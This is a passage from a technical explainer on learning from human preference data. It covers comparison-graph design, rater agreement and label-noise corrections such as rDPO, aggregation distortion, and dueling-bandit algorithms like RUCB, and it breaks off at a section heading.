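Scores in these models can be any number, whereas a thumbs-up rating has only two possible values. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) considers raters who all agree on the order of $n$ items and never make a mistake. Each gives a thumbs-up to every item above a personal threshold, which the developer doesn't know. The ratings then reveal the order of two items only if some rater's threshold falls between them.

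Some neighbouring items will be so close that few raters can separate them. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items takes a number of raters proportional to $n^2$, even if each rater judges every item. Error-free comparisons need only about $n \log n$ judgements. For 100 items, fewer than 700 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank them all, while 10,000 raters giving each item a thumbs up or down would still leave roughly one neighbouring pair unordered.

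This result overstates the practical advantage of comparisons, because real raters can't reliably order two nearly identical answers either. A rough ranking, in which each item is on average within a few places of its true rank, needs only a number of raters proportional to $n$. The result still shows that the extra information in ratings can be hard to use when the scale is coarse and each rater applies it differently.

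### Which pairs to compare

A set of comparisons forms a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that raters have compared. The graph must be connected, meaning that every item can be reached from every other along the lines. If raters compare answers A, B and C with each other, and D, E and F with each other, but never across the two groups, each group has its own unknown zero point, as answers to different prompts do. This problem prevented Shah and colleagues from fitting their model to the photographs in their age task.

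A connected graph can still be a poor one. Suppose raters compare 20 items in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The estimated gap between the first and the last is the sum of 19 smaller gaps, so it includes the errors of all 19. In a star, where raters compare every item with the same central one, any two items are at most two steps apart. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gap between two items after 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over the lines, for 20 items of nearly equal quality with $\sigma_o$ at 1:

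| Comparison graph | Typical pair | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (every pair) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Star | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Barbell (two complete groups of ten, joined by one line) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Chain | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The barbell has 91 different pairs and the star only 19, but the star does better because all the information about how the barbell's two halves compare comes from a single pair.

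In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error over all items is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma_o^2\,d}{\lambda_2\,n}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which records how often raters compare each pair. It is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few comparisons link one part to the rest. Complete graphs and stars reach the best possible error, which grows like $d^2/n$. In chains and barbells the error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$.

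Expanders also reach the best rate. These graphs link each item to only a few others, but the links are scattered so that no large group is poorly connected to the rest. Comparing every pair among 1,000 answers takes 499,500 comparisons, whereas an expander that links each answer to six others has only 3,000 different pairs. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders when the budget is small. A star also needs few pairs, but if the central item is much better or worse than the others, every comparison is lopsided.

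They also tested five kinds of graph on Mechanical Turk, in tasks using circles, photographs and distances. Each task had 140 workers, randomly divided among the graphs. The complete graph generally had the lowest error and the chain the highest, as the theory predicts.

Choosing close pairs conflicts somewhat with choosing a well-connected graph. A developer who compares each answer only with its nearest neighbours in quality avoids lopsided pairs but ends up with a poorly connected chain.

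### Running a pilot

Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot in which raters make a few judgements in each format on items with known answers. A developer can use the results to estimate both noise levels and choose a format accordingly. The noise of scores is the standard deviation of their errors. The developer can calculate the noise of comparisons, $\sigma_o$, from the error rate. If raters get 20% of pairs wrong when the true gap is 1, then $1/\sigma_o$ is 0.84, and $\sigma_o$ is about 1.2.

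A few judgements may not be enough to estimate the noise. With 50 comparisons, an observed error rate of 20% is compatible with true rates from about 9% to 31%, which correspond to values of $\sigma_o$ from 0.75 to 2.0. Even 400 comparisons only narrow the range of $\sigma_o$ to between 1.0 and 1.4. A small pilot can reveal a big difference in noise between formats, but if the noise levels are similar, the choice of format may not matter much.

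Because the theorem's constants are so wide, comparing the two formats' results directly is probably better than estimating their noise. The developer can spend the same amount of money on each format, pool the judgements as in the real project, and check which format's estimates are closer to the known answers. This automatically accounts for labelling time and differences in strictness.

### When a neural network shares information

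Most answers in RLHF data appear in only one comparison, so the comparison graph is mostly separate pairs. A reward model can still learn from these pairs because different answers share features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore describes reward modelling as Bradley–Terry regression, which estimates the effect of features rather than the strength of each answer.

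In the simplest version, the reward is $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the prompt and answer and $w$ is a list of weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, which measures how precisely the comparisons determine the weights:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top$$

Here $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two answers in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the first one wins. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest for evenly matched pairs. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

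But two answers can also be evenly matched because they are nearly the same, and then $\Delta\phi_i$ is close to zero and the comparison gives almost no information. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, such as the number of correct steps in a recipe. Under the formula, a comparison then gives the most information about that feature's weight when the better answer wins about 92% of the time. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Pairs with very different features but similar rewards are informative by both criteria. An example is one answer that is accurate but dull and another that is lively but vague. However, raters also find these pairs hard to judge.

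Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their method picks a set of pairs with a large determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which favors pairs that are both varied and reasonably balanced. It learned more, and more reliably, from the same number of labels than methods that selected only near-ties or only large differences. But an existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge the selected pairs.

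They also found that comparing answers to different prompts usually made learning more efficient. Such comparisons can link rewards across prompts, which ordinary RLHF data doesn't do directly. An AI rater can easily choose between an answer about eggs and a poem, but a person asked which is better may not know what the question means. Scores also link rewards across prompts, without these odd comparisons, if raters use the same standard for every prompt.

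Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of a connected graph to neural networks. A dataset has low connectivity if two reward functions can agree on nearly all the gaps in the training pairs and still disagree about the answers the developer cares about. For a separate reward per item, this reduces to the eigenvalue $\lambda_2$. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on answers from UltraFeedback:

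| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, even though their reward gaps were larger than SHP's. Pukdee and colleagues link this to the datasets' focus on safety, while the test covers general instructions. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Still, the results suggest that a developer should choose pairs that differ in the same ways as the answers the reward model will later score.

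## What do wrong and conflicting labels do to training?

Even with well-chosen pairs, some labels will be wrong, and others will be right for one user but wrong for another. Both problems show up as disagreement between raters.

### How often raters agree

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two raters who compared the same summaries agreed 72% of the time, and two researchers doing the same task agreed 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they discussed the pairs first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that a second group of raters, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screened raters agreed less often, so screening probably wasn't the main reason for the agreement.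 Anthropic did not filter its crowd workers by agreement, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

Recent figures are similar. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use remembered information about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was higher when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%), but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

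We can convert agreement into an error rate if we assume that every pair has a right answer and that each judgement is independently wrong with probability $e$. Two judgements then agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. Agreement of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%, 68% implies 20%, and 63% implies about 25%. But careful raters could also agree only 73% of the time if the answers were close in quality, so agreement rates alone can't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from close answers.

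In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three raters' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone's errors were independent, agreement would have risen to about 78%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people were evenly split, a majority vote wouldn't have helped. Collecting extra labels for each pair could therefore probably remove much of the noise.

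Published agreement figures are often calculated from cleaned data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of answers and rated how strongly they preferred one. Agreement on the raw labels, measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Like Krippendorff's alpha, this measure corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, and removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.88. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 after similar filtering of a larger dataset, built from over 6,400 annotators. Keeping the most similar labels would raise agreement even among people who answered at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how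 often a single rater is right.

Scores are no less noisy than preferences. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness scores began at a kappa of 0.47 and rose to 0.71 after quality checks. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers scored 900 chatbot answers, and each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha.

### What random flips do to the rewards

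The Bradley–Terry model expects mistakes mostly on close pairs, but careless clicks can happen on any pair. If a share $\eta$ of all labels is flipped at random, an answer that truly wins with probability $p$ appears to win with probability

$$p' = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \frac{1}{2} + (1-2\eta)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 20% of preference labels are flipped, a response that should beat another 88% of the time wins about 73% of the time in the data. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a reward gap of 1.0 between the two responses instead of 2.0.

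| True gap | True win rate | Win rate with 20% flips | Fitted gap with 20% flips | Fitted gap with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2.9 | 95% | 77% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 5.0 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 | 0.40 |

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better answer still wins more than half the time, so the correct ranking can still be learned, but it takes more data. For two answers of nearly equal quality, flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.8, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25.

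Random flips shrink large reward gaps the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39. A developer could compensate for all gaps shrinking by the same factor by weakening the drift penalty $\beta$, but uneven shrinkage changes which risks appear worthwhile. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1, C is worse than B by 2.9, and raters compare both with B. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and C otherwise is worse on average than always giving B, by 0.17. The flips shrink the fitted gaps to 0.57 and 1.20, which makes the policy look slightly better than always giving B. Random flips therefore make rare but serious failures look less harmful than they are.

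Random clicking distorts scores less in this way. If a fifth of scores on a scale from 1 to 10 are random, an answer's average score becomes 0.8 times its true value plus 1.1. The gaps between answers all shrink by 20%, so their relative sizes stay the same, although the random scores make each average less precise.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer because they thought that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right choice is. A random pick is correct half the time, so the assumption amounts to 5% flips, and the predicted chance of winning becomes

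$$0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward. This never exceeds 95%, so an occasional loss by a much better answer is no longer a big surprise. If a label contradicts a gap of 5, the ordinary loss pushes the rewards together with a strength of 0.99. With the correction, the strength is only 0.11.

A method called rDPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the loss instead of the prediction. Let $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, where $\Delta$ is the gap in DPO's implied rewards. For a known flip rate $\eta$, rDPO uses

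$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(\Delta)-\eta\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\eta}$$

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Its average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose another loss, for both reward models and DPO:

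$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Multiplying the fraction by the constant $1-\eta$, which doesn't affect training, gives $(1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. With $\eta$ at 5%, this is the prediction Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

All of these methods need a flip rate, which developers rarely know. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives rDPO the true rate in its experiments. Wang and colleagues tune $a$ and prove that setting it too high is harmless, but their proof assumes that one answer in every pair is certainly better, so that every dissenting label is an error.

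The assumed flip rate can greatly change the fitted reward gap. If raters truly prefer A to B 73% of the time and no labels are flipped, a developer who corrects for 20% flips will infer a true win rate of 88% and double the gap from 1 to 2. If the developer assumes 40% flips, the model can't predict A winning more than 60% of labels, so the fitted gap grows without limit and a real difference of opinion is treated as near certainty.

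### Experiments with added noise

To measure how wrong labels affect the finished policy, Wang and colleagues flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B with several versions of DPO and had GPT-5 compare each trained model's outputs with those of the model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won, so 50% means no improvement. UDPO is the DPO version of their new loss.

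| Method | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | Reddit, 0% | Reddit, 20% | Reddit, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Identity preference optimization | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Ordinary DPO lost about 16 percentage points on both datasets when 40% of labels were flipped. The corrected versions lost much less on HH and about 9 points on Reddit, but they were already well ahead on Reddit without added noise. Errors in the original labels might explain some of that lead. Identity preference optimization had the same lead without using a flip rate, so much of the lead may come from other differences between the loss functions.

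For reward models, the correction helped less on HH. When the reward model picked the best of 20 answers, the win rate fell from 80.0% to 69.7% with the ordinary loss and from 81.4% to 72.6% with the corrected loss.

Other experiments differ on how much damage flipped labels do. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can cut the win rate by 30%, far more than Wang and colleagues found. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that rDPO slowed the decline in performance but still did noticeably worse at the higher flip rates.

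Instead of correcting the loss, researchers can remove suspicious labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that this generally made reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better than nothing, and leaving out raters who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help. The project usually collected just one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs instead. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that removing labels carries another risk, because the pairs everyone agrees on may teach the model only superficial differences.

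The evidence for strict quality control is mostly indirect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites earlier tests in which Llama-3-70B reward models trained on HH and two other datasets scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so cleaner labels may explain only part of the difference.

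### Errors that all point the same way

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5 units of reward, but raters judge as if length added 1 unit to the long answer. The short answer then wins only 38% of comparisons. A developer could estimate that win rate to within about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000, but the estimates would still center on 38%, which is too low. Taking the majority vote of three raters increases the error, because the short answer then wins only 32% of the time.

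Style can have the same effect, as can agreement with the rater's opinions. If most raters believe that salt makes water boil much faster, they may prefer an egg recipe that repeats the claim. The reward model then accurately learns this preference from the labels, and the policy learns to repeat the claim.

Corrections designed for random label flips can fail when the flips depend on a feature of the answers, such as length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this by flipping labels according to answer length, so that the data favored shorter answers. Dr.DPO, a noise-resistant method, had handled random flips better than the other existing methods in the CompassDPO experiments, but it did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length.

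*When Human Preferences Flip* instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features of the answers. This can help when errors are concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. But if nearly all raters favor long answers, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether this is a mistake or what people want. The developer needs other evidence, such as a smaller set of answers that experts have checked.

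AI raters can share a bias too. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models may be more careful, or they may have learned similar biases from similar training data.

Switching to scores wouldn't remove these biases, because a rater who likes long answers can also give them higher scores. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters favored the second answer more often than the first, whether they were comparing answers or scoring them. They preferred the second in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they scored the second as more helpful in 39.3% and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so this pattern might not be a bias.

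Raters' standards can also shift together over time. To check for this, the summarisation team kept asking raters to compare human-written summaries with summaries from the same early model, and found that the raters' preferences stayed roughly constant. By contrast, an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that absolute scores tended to drift as the policy changed and raters adjusted to its new outputs.

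### Disagreement without error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as divergent if raters favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, where raters compared the answers directly, 39% of pairs were divergent. In HelpSteer2, where raters scored both answers and the researchers compared the scores, 24% were.

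The researchers then read samples of divergent pairs and recorded possible causes, often more than one per pair. Raters disagreed about length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear prompts contributed to disagreement in about a fifth of each sample, and factual or other errors did so in 14% and 24%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Categorising the causes required judgement, and the researchers agreed with each other moderately, with alphas of 0.68 and 0.62.

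When raters disagree about a pair of answers, a common approach is to keep only the majority's choice. If 60% of users prefer answer A, the gap between the two rewards should be about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry model. But after a majority vote, the pair has the same label as it would if everyone had preferred A. Training on every rater's label preserves the split in principle, but the model still has to learn from the text which answers divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that even when standard reward models trained on all the labels, they gave similar reward gaps to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed.

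Reward models trained on scores did this too. A model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores predicted a gap of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed, and 1.34 when different raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Each gap is measured in favor of the answer the model prefers, so it can't be negative and small random differences don't cancel out. Even so, the two gaps should differ much more. Zhang and colleagues got better results by predicting a range of rewards for each answer, which made divisive pairs easier to identify.

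Some disagreement comes from asking people to combine several qualities into one judgement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time when asked which answer was more helpful and 66.5% when asked which was safer, but only 61.7% when a single question covered both. Training on the combined labels also improved harmlessness much less than training on separate labels. A single overall score would probably have the same problem, because each rater would still have to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

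*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who prefer each answer as the training target. This method needs at least two labels per pair. One of the paper's datasets had a single label for most pairs, so the researchers could use only a small part of it.

### What pooling loses

Even a perfectly measured share can point to the wrong answer, because it doesn't show how much each group cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They give every user a value between 0 and 1 for each answer, and define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Each user compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

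$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(k\,(u_A-u_B)\right)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the user's values for the two answers, and a larger $k$ means more consistent choices.

Suppose $k$ is 5. One in five users values answer A at 1 and B at 0, perhaps because only A warns about an allergy they have. The other four value A at 0 and B at 0.1.

| | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
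|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 50% |

The pooled labels show a tie, although A is worth 2.5 times as much as B on average. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but because the logistic curve flattens, each minority user shifts the win rate only about four times as much as each majority user. If the minority were 15% of users, B would win 53% of comparisons and get the higher reward, even though A would still have the higher average value.

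Gölz and colleagues prove that, with many possible answers and one comparison per user, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This is about 2.5 when $k$ is 5 and about 5 when $k$ is 10. Adding users doesn't help, because different sets of values can produce the same win rates. Standard RLHF and DPO can do worse. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, their distortion is at most the square of the expression, or about 6.4 when $k$ is 5.

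When training limits how far the policy can drift from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. In the example behind this result, nearly everyone likes answer C, but the starting model almost never writes it. The majority likes A slightly, and a tiny minority loves B. Most comparisons pit A or B against C, and both usually lose, but B wins slightly more often because of its few enthusiasts, so it gets a higher reward than A. The policy can't move far enough to produce C, so it settles on B even though almost nobody wants it.

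These are worst cases, and the last one occurs only when the compared answers come from a very different distribution than the starting model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two distributions match. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to match or beat every other permitted policy instead of fitting a reward, always achieves the best possible guarantee.

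Scores could avoid this loss. If users reported their values honestly on a shared scale, the averages would be 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B, and A would win. But people use scales differently, and the usual remedy of standardising each person's scores can erase how strongly they prefer one answer to another. If A and B were the only answers each person scored, standardising would turn the minority's 1 and 0 into +1 and −1, and the majority's 0 and 0.1 into −1 and +1. Both preferences would then count as equally strong, and B would win easily.

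## How does a bandit problem change when only comparisons are seen?

The reward models discussed so far learn from labels that raters have already given. A system can also learn while people are using it, but it can learn that an answer is worse only after showing it to someone. Researchers study this tradeoff as a bandit problem.

### Learning from rewards

A cook serves one of five frozen meals each evening. In an ordinary bandit problem, the family scores each dinner between 0 and 1, and the cook keeps an average score for each meal, or "arm" in slot-machine jargon. Always serving the meal with the highest average would be a mistake, because a good meal that scored badly once might never be served again.

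The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) solves this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. As Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, give it, the cook in round $t$ serves the meal $x$ with the largest

$$\hat\mu_x + \sqrt{\frac{(\alpha+2)\ln t}{2n_x}}$$

where $\hat\mu_x$ is the meal's average score, $n_x$ is how often the cook has served it, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and it is round 1,000. A meal that has averaged 0.7 over 400 dinners gets a total of 0.86, and one that has averaged 0.6 over 100 dinners gets 0.92. The cook serves the second one, and its bonus shrinks.

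Regret is the total shortfall compared with always serving the best meal. Ruling out a meal that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ takes roughly $\ln T/\Delta^2$ of the $T$ dinners. Each of those dinners adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the meal adds about $\ln T/\Delta$ in total. This grows very slowly with $T$, since going from a thousand dinners to a million only doubles $\ln T$.

### Two arms and one winner

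*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) describes a learner that picks two arms and sees only which one wins, not a reward for either. At the same time, Yue and Joachims studied a version with a continuous range of arms. Both versions were motivated by search engines, which can merge the results of two ranking rules into one list and count how often people click each rule's results. This is more reliable than asking people how good a list is.

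The learner needs a definition of regret that doesn't use rewards. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, use the average advantage that the best arm would have over the two arms in the pair:

$$r_t = \frac{\Delta_i+\Delta_j}{2}, \qquad \Delta_k = P(\text{best arm beats } k) - \frac{1}{2}$$

Ailon and colleagues reprint win rates for six ranking rules, estimated from a working search engine. The best rule beat the second-best 55% of the time and the worst 61% of the time, margins of 0.05 and 0.11 over an even split. The regret from comparing the second-best with the worst is the average of those margins, 0.08.

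This is a version of what Yue and colleagues call strong regret. They also define weak regret, which counts only the better arm of the pair and would be 0.05 here. Weak regret makes sense if the user can ignore the worse option. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) recommends averaging over both arms when the worse one can do harm, as in a clinical trial.

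If the learner compares the best arm with itself, the strong regret is zero because both options are the best available. But the result is random, with even odds, so the learner finds out nothing. In an ordinary bandit, serving the best meal again also improves the estimate of its score, whereas a dueling learner has to show something worse to get any information. Weak regret avoids this conflict, since comparing the best arm with any other arm adds no regret.

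### Relative upper confidence bound

Zoghi and colleagues adapted UCB to comparisons. Their algorithm, RUCB, keeps a table of how often each arm has beaten each other arm. From $w_{ij}$ wins for arm $i$ in $n_{ij}$ comparisons with arm $j$, it calculates an optimistic win rate:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Suppose the cook now serves two meals each evening and asks which was better. After 200 evenings, with $\alpha$ at 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, the table might look like this:

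| Pair | Wins | Optimistic rate, first meal | Optimistic rate, second meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne and curry | 58–42 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Lasagne and soup | 45–15 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Curry and soup | 26–14 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

RUCB first lists the arms that could still be the best, meaning those with an optimistic rate of at least 1/2 against every other arm. Lasagne and curry stay, but soup drops out because even its optimistic rate against lasagne is only 0.46.

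RUCB then picks a champion from the list at random. If an arm was once the only one on the list and has stayed on it since, RUCB picks that arm half the time.

The challenger is then the arm with the highest optimistic rate against the champion. If lasagne is the champion, the challenger is curry, at 0.58. If curry is the champion, the challenger is lasagne, at 0.74. In either case, the cook serves both dishes and updates the table.

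An arm's rate against itself is fixed at 1/2, so the cook compares lasagne with itself only when every other meal's optimistic rate against it has fallen below 1/2. If lasagne keeps beating curry 58% of the time, curry's rate falls that far after about 500 comparisons of the two. Once all the other meals' rates are below 1/2, the cook mostly serves lasagne alone. But $\ln t$ keeps rising while the number of comparisons with curry doesn't, so curry's optimistic rate eventually rises back above 1/2 and the cook has to compare the two again.

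By round 10,000, the cook would have compared lasagne with curry about 730 times, adding about 29 to the regret, and with soup about 75 times, adding about 9. Most of the regret comes from curry, the close competitor, even though each comparison with it adds less.

Zoghi and colleagues used simulated clicks to test RUCB on problems with up to 64 arms, each a rule for ranking search results. After 4.5 million comparisons, its average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the better of the two earlier algorithms they tested.

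### Turning comparisons back into rewards

An ordinary bandit algorithm does poorly on comparisons if it treats each pair of arms as a single arm and counts a win for the first member as the reward. It then searches for the most lopsided pair, which is the best arm against the worst. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that regret under this approach grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

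Ailon and colleagues found reductions that do work. They assume that each arm has an underlying reward between 0 and 1 and that the link function is a straight line, so an arm with reward $v$ beats one with reward $u$ with probability $(1+v-u)/2$. If the opponent is always drawn from the same mix of arms, with average reward $\mu'$, arm $y$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1+\mu(y)-\mu'}{2}$$

An arm's win rate is then half its reward plus a constant. An ordinary bandit algorithm that treats each win as a reward of 1 and each loss as 0 will find the best arm.

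The choice of opponents also has to improve, or they will keep adding to the regret. Doubler, one of the reductions, draws the left arm from a fixed mix while an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right arm. It runs in periods of 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on, and after each period it replaces the mix with the arms that the algorithm chose during that period. These restarts multiply the regret by a factor of about $\ln T$.

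MultiSBM avoids the extra factor by running a separate copy of UCB for each possible left arm. If lasagne is on the left, lasagne's copy chooses the right arm, say curry, and learns from the result. Curry moves to the left in the next round, and curry's copy chooses the right arm. Each copy's left arm never changes, so the copy has an ordinary bandit problem to solve. As the copies improve, they choose the best arm more often, so that arm is on the left more often and its copy gets more data. Ailon and colleagues prove that the best arm's copy accounts for most of the regret in the long run.

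### What the missing rewards cost

These are the parts of the proven bounds that grow with the number of rounds, leaving out constant factors:

| Algorithm | Feedback | Assumption | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Rewards | None about comparisons | $\sum_j \frac{1}{\Delta_j}\ln T$ |
| Doubler with UCB | Comparisons | Underlying rewards, straight-line link | $\sum_j \frac{1}{\Delta_j}(\ln T)^2$ |
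| MultiSBM with UCB | Comparisons | Underlying rewards, straight-line link | $\sum_j \frac{1}{\Delta_j}\ln T$ |
| RUCB | Comparisons | One arm beats every other | $\sum_j \frac{\Delta_j+4\Delta_{\max}}{\Delta_j^2}\ln T$ |

For RUCB, $\Delta_j$ is a gap in win rate, and for the others it is a gap in reward. $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap.

MultiSBM's regret grows at the same rate as UCB's, so under its assumptions, seeing comparisons instead of rewards increases regret by only a constant factor. The same is true of RUCB if all the gaps are similar, but its regret bound is worse if they vary a lot. Relative to $1/\Delta_j$, an arm's term in that bound is 5 times as large when all gaps are equal, but 161 times as large when its own gap is 0.01 and the largest is 0.4. Comparisons can't lead to much lower regret than rewards either, because, as Ailon and colleagues point out, a dueling algorithm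 can be used to solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret.

The result for RUCB is surprising because 100 arms form 4,950 pairs, each with its own unknown win rate. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) describes this as the main difficulty of the problem, since a learner could test each arm against any of the $K-1$ others. But a learner can rule out an arm by finding one opponent that beats it, so if one arm beats all the rest, the 99 pairs that include it are enough to rule out the others.

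Both guarantees are about the very long run. MultiSBM's full bound includes a term of order $K\ln K$ beside $\ln T$. Even with six arms, $\ln T$ is the smaller of the two for about the first 47,000 rounds. RUCB's bound also has a part that does not grow with $T$. With 100 arms, a winner that beats each other arm 60% of the time, and $\alpha = 1$, that part is about 6 million, which is more than any learner could lose in the first 60 million rounds. RUCB's good experimental results are therefore better evidence of its practical value than its bound.

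### When no arm beats all the others

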